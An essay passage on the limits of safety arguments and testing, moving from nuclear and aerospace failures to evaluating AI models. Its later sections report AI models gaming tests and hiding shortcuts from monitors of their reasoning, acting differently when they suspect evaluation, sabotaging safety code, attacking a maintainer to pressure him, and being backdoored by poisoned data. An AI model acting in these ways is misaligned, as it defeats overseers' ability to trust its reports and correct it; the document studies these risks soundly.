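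### Putting a number on the doubt

Nobody keeps statistics on how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues looked for substitutes, such as the retraction rate of scientific papers. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions result from honest mistakes. The true rate of serious flaws is presumably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

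They also used hospital records, since staff who calculate doses have every reason to get them right. About 1 to 2 per cent of doses are wrong. People who assess catastrophic risks are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They consider one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors.

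An assessor can estimate the chance that a long argument is flawed by counting its steps. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists had to consider whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential paper put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the whole argument had about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk the paper estimated.

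These substitutes are crude. Medical papers may be a poor guide to physics or engineering, and most of the errors in the *Nature* sample were slips in rounding and copying, which need not affect a paper's conclusion. A sensible first estimate seems to be that between one in 1,000 and a few in 100 arguments that no outsider has rechecked contain a mistake large enough to change the answer. That overlaps with the range that Littlewood and Rushby found credible for the chance of a fault in a simple, well-checked software channel.

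The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that few people know what value to give it, and suggest working backwards from the risk that people would accept. Suppose society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of destroying the planet must then be below about one in 6.5 million. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15 per cent. Anyone relying on the argument then has to explain why the figure should be that low, which is easier to debate than an unexplained guess.

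### Whether the method justifies doubting everything

Doubt about an argument should change a decision only when there is some reason to think one option more dangerous than the other. The method therefore does not forbid every action whose safety argument might be flawed. Nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out.

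*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If even a tiny probability matters when the possible disaster is big enough, anyone can get their way by inventing a big enough disaster. The paper argues that this has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities of disaster people propose for AI are far from tiny.

A second argument that does not depend on the first also reduces the doubt. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Mangano and his co-author gave three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature, would already have revealed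 the danger. If that was wrong too, any black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments rely on physics, so they are not fully independent, but one mistake is unlikely to invalidate them all.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. In one example, they raise a published risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who gives them only a 10 per cent chance of being right, and would otherwise take the published figure at face value, should still raise the estimate to about one in 10 million.

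The replies deal with the pencil, but critics can still make almost any project look reckless by choosing a high enough value for P(X|not A). The best way to limit this is probably to ask them for a specific way the argument could be wrong and a reason why that mistake would lead to disaster. Engineering history has many specific mistakes to learn from.

### The plutonium gun bomb

Los Alamos first put most of its effort into a plutonium gun bomb. Oppenheimer gave it priority in early 1943 because it seemed the least uncertain option, and the laboratory assumed the design would be easy to adapt for uranium.

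In November 1942 James Conant, a senior science administrator in Washington, heard that James Chadwick thought impurities might make plutonium impractical for weapons. Impurities can supply stray neutrons that start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before most of the plutonium has reacted. Groves set up a committee of four, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who later wanted a full test of Little Boy. The committee concluded that higher purity would overcome any problem.

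Higher purity was a good answer to part of the problem, because chemists can remove other elements from plutonium. But plutonium left in a reactor tends to absorb extra neutrons, which turn some of it into plutonium-240, a form whose atoms split spontaneously far more often. Chemical purification cannot remove plutonium-240, because it is still plutonium. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that it was likely to form, according to the US Department of Energy.

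Los Alamos meanwhile tested the parts of the gun, but it had no plutonium for those tests, and its staff were partly guessing at the metal's properties. The first samples they measured came from a cyclotron and contained much less plutonium-240 than reactor-made plutonium would. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè measured reactor-made plutonium and found that it split spontaneously about five times as often as expected. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) calls this "a shocking discovery". Further work confirmed the result, and on 17 July Los Alamos abandoned the design.

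The premise about measured materials failed because the committee had reasoned about a purer metal than the one it would get. Measuring the real material was enough to expose the mistake. A full-system test would presumably have exposed it too, but only about a year later, when the laboratory had enough plutonium for a bomb.

The mistake still slowed work on implosion. The head of ordnance at Los Alamos had given implosion a low priority because the gun design "seemed so simple and practical", in the Department of Energy's words. When the plutonium gun failed, implosion seemed unlikely to work. Oppenheimer had backed the argument for the gun, but he had also set up a small group to study implosion in case the gun bomb went off too early.

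### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos had predicted an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT, and the bomb produced 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The designers understood the theory, but their model left out an important reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they expected only one to contribute to the explosion. The other also reacted, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI. Ord and colleagues write that it supplied most of the energy. As with the plutonium gun, a premise about materials was wrong, but this time the designers knew what the fuel contained and misjudged how one ingredient would behave.

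Castle Bravo was itself a full-system test, and it revealed the mistake. But a test reveals a dangerous mistake safely only if the people running it have allowed for results they did not predict. A larger explosion than expected was the main danger in a test near inhabited islands, though it would not have counted as a failure over Hiroshima.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, took off on 4 June 1996 and within about 40 seconds veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

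The software ran in the units that measure the rocket's motion and orientation. One function aligned these units before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could resume quickly after a late halt in the countdown. They had done this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

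The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a number format with an upper limit. Engineers had identified seven values that might grow too large and protected the software against four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

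The premise about tested conditions was false, and the requirements were incomplete. The supplier had tested the units beyond the heat, vibration and other stresses expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had tested them on the new rocket's flight path. The partners had agreed to leave that path out of the specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted that the engineers' reasons were technically valid but thought it risky to rely on earlier qualification or on the record of Ariane 4.

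Engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated signals for the planned flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's turning. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way. The board objected to the attitude behind the decision, that software is correct until someone shows it is faulty, and recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

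### Genesis

Genesis was a NASA spacecraft that collected particles from the solar wind. Its capsule returned to Earth on 8 September 2004, but the parachutes did not open, and it hit the Utah desert at 311 kilometres an hour. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to a set of small switches that should have detected the capsule slowing down in the atmosphere. Each contained a mass that was supposed to press against a spring and start the timer for the parachutes. Technicians had followed incorrect drawings that showed the switches upside down, so the masses could not compress the springs.

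Much of the design came from Stardust, an earlier capsule, so people on the project trusted it. But engineers had moved the switches to a different circuit board. According to another NASA account of the accident, some of them saw that this departed from the older design but did not make this clear to the rest of the project. One contributor to NASA's ASK Magazine (2013) complained of constantly seeing the claim "I don't have to test because it's heritage" in proposals.

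The Genesis project had planned to spin the electronics in a centrifuge, as Stardust's engineers had done, to check that the switches faced the right way. Instead, an electrical engineer inspected the drawings and compared them with Stardust's. He lacked the background to review complex mechanical drawings and missed the mistake. Managers learned of the change from a single line in two review presentations, which stated that the check had moved to a "unit test" and that a separate test was not required. They assumed that the unit test would show which way the switches faced, but it showed only that the switches could complete an electrical circuit.

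The premise about tested parts failed here because the tests of the switches did not cover the one thing they had to do. Genesis is also the hardest of these cases to reconcile with trust in simple designs, because a weight on a spring is about as simple as a part can be. That simplicity would have made the centrifuge test easy to interpret, but it probably also made the test easier to drop.

### Untested designs that worked

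These cases show how convincing arguments fail, but not how often they do. Governments and space agencies investigate crashes, but they rarely investigate a project that skipped a test and succeeded. Few people hear about the skipped test unless the project was famous. An estimate of P(not A) based on famous accidents would therefore be much too high.

The first nuclear reactor is one of the successes that people remember. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi ran it beneath the stands of a sports ground in the middle of Chicago, without a containment building. Before an assistant pulled the control rod out for the last time, Fermi announced that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times, and then he shut the reactor down. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits the safe result to his understanding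 but concedes that he could have met a surprise like Castle Bravo's. He had also kept the power low and raised it in steps, so he was relying on tests as well as his theory.

Flawed arguments that do no harm are also easy to miss, and leaving them out makes arguments look more reliable than they are. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. Physicists had been reassured because the Earth, the Moon and the stars had survived billions of years of natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, and their estimate of the risk was lower than the original. As far as anyone can tell, the collider had been safe, though its operators had relied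 on a flawed argument.

Stardust could easily have become another case of a skipped test that went unnoticed. If its engineers had dropped their centrifuge test, as the Genesis project did, its switches would still have faced the right way, and no board of inquiry would have recorded the omission.

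## What a test is worth

The Genesis project dropped a centrifuge test that would probably have saved its capsule. No project can run every test that somebody might later wish for, though, so engineers have to decide which tests to pay for. One way to decide is to treat a test as a purchase of information. The information is valuable only if the system would have failed, the test would have revealed the problem, and people would have acted on the result. A test is therefore worth running when:

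chance of failure × share of failures the test would catch × loss avoided > cost of the test

The drawbacks of a test include any delay and anything it destroys. The loss it avoids is the difference between the harm from a failure in use and the harm from one discovered in time. If managers would go ahead whatever the result, the test avoids no loss and is worth nothing to them.

### Two tests at the same level of confidence

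The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation has built one unit of a new device and is 98 per cent sure it will work. A failure in use would cost $100 million more than a failure in a test, and a full-system test would catch 90 per cent of failures. The test is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $1.8 million.

Suppose the test destroys the device and a replacement takes four months to build. If the device costs $10 million and each month of delay costs $5 million, the test costs $30 million, and the organisation is right to skip it. But if the organisation can test the device overnight for $100,000 without damaging it, the test is worth 18 times its cost, and skipping it would be foolish even though the device is equally likely to fail in both cases.

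By the same calculation, the organisation can reasonably skip the destructive test if it is more than about 67 per cent sure of the device, but it must be about 99.9 per cent sure to skip the overnight test. Little Boy's makers had enough uranium for only one bomb, so their choice was like the one about the destructive test.

Testing an AI model is usually more like the overnight test. A developer can run many copies of a model, and an evaluation uses none of them up. The evaluation takes computing power and staff time, and may delay release by some weeks. A developer who wants to skip it needs either very high confidence in the model or good reason to think the delay would be extremely expensive.

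Even a poor test can be worth running if it uses few resources, but passing it should not reassure a developer much. The overnight test would still be worth running if it caught only 5 per cent of failures, but passing it would then lower the chance of failure only from 2 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. Passing the original version would lower it to about 0.2 per cent.

### Whose losses count

The planners in 1945 counted what their own side would lose if the bomb failed, such as the element of surprise and the uranium. A dud would have been no loss to the people of Hiroshima. People can use this kind of calculation to judge whether a test serves their purpose, but not whether the purpose is good.

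A company that releases a product may also leave most of the people it could harm out of its calculation. Suppose the maker of the invented device would bear only $5 million of the $100 million loss, and customers and strangers would bear the rest. The overnight test is then worth $1.8 million to everyone together but only $90,000 to the company, which is less than the test costs. The company would save money by skipping it. It would decide differently if a court could make it pay for more of the harm.

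Delay can also hurt people outside the company, such as patients waiting for a useful medical product, and a fair assessment of delay includes their losses. But the company has an obvious interest in citing those losses, so it is reasonable to ask how it estimated them.

### How little a pass proves by itself

If we know nothing about a success rate, we can treat every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that, under this assumption, the probability of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 2/3 after one success, 11/12 after ten, and 99 per cent after 98.

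In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used this rule to judge software companies' methods. They point out that a method that has always worked may have been used only a few times. If a company's last ten products met their targets and we know nothing else, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing. They think even this is probably optimistic, because a new product is seldom similar enough to the old ones.

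A run of passes also lets us put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, independently each time, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large, that chance falls to 5 per cent at a failure rate of about 3/n. So after n passes in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

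A confidence level of 95 per cent means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean the system is 95 per cent likely to be good enough, because that also depends on what we had reason to believe before testing. For a single test, the exact formula replaces 3/n and gives a limit of 95 per cent, so at this level of confidence one pass rules out only systems that fail more than 95 times in 100.

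### Very low failure rates

A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is reasonable because even a system that just met the target would have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing cannot show that complex software meets such a target. In their analysis, an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

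An observer with good reason to trust the program beforehand needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust. In one example, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

Fixing each fault as it appears does not help much either. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers are soon left with faults that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the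 only way to be confident that it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their earlier argument still held. They wrote that the limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheaper computers had by then made it possible to simulate far more tests, but engineers who run millions of simulated tests also have to trust the simulation and the program that marks the results.

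### When test results are linked

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines the case where an assessor is unsure of this. Its model has one number for the failure rate and another for the chance that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. In one example, the assessor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the results are positively linked, so that passes tend to follow passes. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the system consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

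This confidence rises at first as the passes accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because even a very good system, unless it was perfect, would fail occasionally in a long enough series of independent tests, whereas a bad system that passes the first test will pass all the rest if the results are completely linked. After an extremely long run of passes, a cautious assessor should therefore suspect that the tests are too easy or that the marking is wrong.

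In the most extreme case, a system that just misses a target of one failure in 10,000 has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many there are. Salako and Zhao's early results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor already has some confidence that the software contains no faults. A simple design can give the assessor that confidence, so extra tests may be more useful for a simple system than for a complex one.

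A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. An isolated failure at least shows that the tests can detect a fault and that their results can differ.

### Why one explosion told Los Alamos so much

By Laplace's rule, the Trinity test would have raised the chance that the next plutonium bomb would work to only two in three. Los Alamos learned much more because its scientists had a theory that applied to every bomb of that design. If they had been wrong about implosion, nearly every bomb would have failed for the same reason.

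Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that before the test there was a 20 per cent chance that the theory was wrong, and that 5 per cent of bombs would work if it was wrong and 95 per cent if it was right. A successful explosion is 19 times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. After one success, the chance that the theory is wrong falls from 20 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, and the chance that the next bomb will work rises from 77 per cent to about 94 per cent.

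The remaining risk comes mostly from faults in individual bombs, such as bad assembly, which testing another bomb can do little to rule out. When results are closely linked, the first test provides most of the information, so a second would have added much less. This was a great help to Los Alamos, which wanted to know whether the design basically worked, but it would not have helped anyone trying to show that only one bomb in 10,000 would fail.

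Trinity showed that the device worked, and it also let the scientists measure the explosion and compare it with their predictions. A theory that gets the details right deserves more trust than one that only predicts that something will happen.

### What an AI evaluation shows

No comparable theory links an AI model's answer to one question with its answers to all the others, so a developer has to rely much more on the statistics. These are discouraging for a product with very many users.

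Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million uses. In a billion uses, which is not many for a popular chatbot, it will do so about 1,000 times. If the developer tests it on 10,000 questions before release, there is a 99 per cent chance that no failure will appear. By the 3/n rule, that clean result is compatible with a failure rate of three in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean results, which would still not rule out 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

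These figures also overstate how much the evaluation shows, because they assume that the questions are a random sample of what users will ask and that the developer marks every answer correctly. If the 10,000 questions are variations on 50 basic ones, their results may be so closely linked that they provide little more evidence than 50 tests would. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another.

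Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. These scores are useful for comparing two models, and comparing them takes far fewer tests than trying to show that failures are extremely rare. But the scores don't show how often either model will fail in use.

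Developers can make the questions more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and simulates how a new model would handle them. But the method does not reduce the number of tests needed to show a very low failure rate, and people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one.

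A failure in an evaluation is usually better evidence than a pass, because one example is enough to show that something can happen. Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made Anthropic less certain about its models, so its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. Misaligned models are those that act against their developers' intentions.

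### Models that recognise a test

Uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It sometimes shows in the model's written reasoning, but not always, so researchers also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity.

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card's findings, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In June Anthropic described the rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

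*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November: in 43 per cent of transcripts, awareness of the test seemed to shape something the model chose to do. An AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and the percentage covers scores of 6 or more. The figures for earlier models were 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. These cannot be compared directly with the 29 per cent for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic counted something different. Mythos 5.2 presumably recognised the test in more transcripts than the 43 per cent, but cheema finds the card unclear about this.

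A test result is still good evidence if the model recognises the test but behaves as it would anywhere else. The result's worth depends on how much the model's behaviour changes, and cheema's main complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this.

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. In some cases, the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Part of its good behaviour may therefore have depended on thinking that the situation was not real, although suppressing these patterns could have had other effects.

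Another experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. It cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions opened with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

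Awareness does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models dealt with things like warnings and restrictions in evaluations and in similar real work. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. That may help explain the Fable result, since the added sentence told the model what the benchmark measured. These findings also mean that developers cannot correct for awareness simply by marking every score down.

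Tests of ability have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers, so its score could overstate its ability.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested. In another example with invented numbers, an unsafe model misbehaves in one in 100 test situations when it does not suspect a test. It has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 such tests, so a clean record would be fairly strong evidence that a model is safe. If the unsafe model recognises 40 per cent of the tests at random and behaves well in those, only the other 180 can expose it, and its chance of a clean record rises to about 16 per cent. The developer could make up for this by running 500 tests.

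But recognition is unlikely to be random. The situations most likely to reveal dangerous behaviour are often the strangest, and so the easiest to recognise as tests. If the model recognises as a test every situation in which it would otherwise misbehave, it will pass any number of tests of this kind, whether 300 or three million. This is the extreme case of the linked results that Salako and Zhao described.

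Developers can try to build tests that a model cannot tell from real use, but they then have to check whether they succeeded. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this check itself needs data from deployment. Researchers can look for signs in a model's reasoning or internal activity that it suspects a test, but to know whether these signs are reliable, they have to compare them with the model's behavior in real use. They have no such data before a model's first deployment, and data from earlier models help only if the new one behaves in much the same way.

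## Why a learned model's design does not predict its failures

Tests alone cannot establish that an AI model is safe. Los Alamos relied on the simple design of the Hiroshima bomb, but a language model's design does not predict its failures, even though the program that produces the model can be short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines and trains a model in about 600 lines of code and can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Companies write much longer programs, largely because they spread the work over thousands of chips, but the basic method is the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", which is training a predictor on a very large amount of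 data.

### How training sets behaviour

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of a text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. The multiplications use billions of numbers called weights, which start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless.

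The training program then gives the model a piece of text and checks how well it predicts each next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability p to "chocolate". The program calculates the negative natural logarithm of p, which is 0.69 if p is 50 per cent and 3.0 if p is 5 per cent. The average of these values over many tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

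Calculus gives the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The training program repeats these small adjustments to the model's weights with more text until it has covered trillions of tokens. No line of the program deals with chemistry, politeness or lying. But if knowing some chemistry or the habits of liars would help the model predict text, the adjustments tend to store that knowledge in the weights.

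This first stage is pretraining. In the next, supervised fine-tuning, developers use much the same procedure on examples of the answers they want. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the weights change in whatever way raises the score, a model that is supposed to repair faulty code might instead learn to alter the tests that the code has to pass. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking.

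A model's behavior therefore depends on its weights, which depend heavily on the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how heavily by training small models on various combinations of published designs and public datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They measured ability on fairly easy questions, not safety.

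### The five premises applied to a language model

The argument from simplicity fails for general-purpose models because it starts from a complete statement of how the system should behave, and nobody has one. Anthropic describes an incident in which an autonomous AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. When the library's maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A rule against this is easy to write now, but few people would have thought to include one in a specification for a coding assistant.

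The premise about tested parts is hard to apply to a learned model. The obvious parts are its weights, but a single weight has no function of its own. An engineer can confirm that a weight is 0.03 but cannot say whether 0.03 is right. Larger parts, such as layers, do not have separate functions to test either, because they all take part in nearly everything the model does.

Engineers know the rules for combining a model's weights better than Los Alamos knew its physics, because those rules are ordinary arithmetic that a computer can carry out almost exactly. But they can usually apply them only by running the model on a particular input. The physicists of 1945 could predict a chain reaction from a few measured quantities without setting off an explosion. Nobody has a comparable shortcut for predicting a model's behaviour from its billions of weights, and nobody can try every input. A model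 that recognises 100,000 different tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs.

Users can type anything, so they will go outside the tested conditions, and an agent that browses the web will open pages that did not exist when its developer tested it. Ariane 5 failed because one value went outside the range its engineers had assumed, and nobody has listed such ranges for a language model.

Materials are a more mixed case. The weights are stored in a file and every copy is the same, so a developer has less to fear from wear or a bad batch than a manufacturer of bombs or switches. But nobody has inspected most of the training data. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. Small impurities in the data can also matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025)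 showed that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. This worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones were trained on over 20 times as much text. Similarly, a small amount of one isotope ruined the plutonium gun, whose design was otherwise sound.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a controlled experiment on how much behaviour can vary when the design stays the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

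They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. On a broader set, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions. In the version that *Nature* published in 2026, the rate for some models reached 50 per cent.

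A copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Nor did a copy fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where users asked for it for an educational purpose, such as a computer security class. This copy and the misaligned one had the same design and starting weights, and were trained on the same code from the assistant. Only the users' requests differed, so no engineer could have predicted from the design which copy would become misaligned.

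The effect also varied between models and, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's open models. In another version of the experiment, the model gave insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared mainly when the phrase was present, so a developer who did not know the phrase could have tested the model at length and found almost nothing.

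Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident, and others have since looked for the cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internal activity of models before and after such training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They found patterns that corresponded to characters in the pretraining text, including a toxic one that became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. A model seems able to fit the insecure examples by becoming more like a character who would write them. This would also explain the educational comparison, because a teacher who supplies flawed code on request is not malicious.

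*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different account, in which the new training erodes the model's earlier safety training. The two accounts are partly compatible, but Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in models without any safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation.

Neither account quite explains why training leads to a general change when the examples require only a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models that gave bad advice in one field and behaved well elsewhere, but only by adding an explicit penalty for changing the model's behaviour in other fields. The general change fitted the examples at least as well with a smaller adjustment to the weights, and it was more stable when the researchers disturbed it. Ordinary training therefore tends to reach the general change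 first.

Reward hacking is harder for a company to avoid than training its models on insecure code. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Changing one sentence in the training instructions, to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, removed most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. The users' requests had a similarly large effect in the original experiment.

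People can now make reasonable guesses about which kinds of training will produce broad misbehaviour, but they learned this from experiments on finished models, and the early results surprised them.

### A penalty that hid the problem

Google found another unplanned effect while preparing the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts could accidentally affect this reasoning as well as the model's solutions. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the result does not describe Argon.

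During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while the features of the solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who watched only the words would have thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

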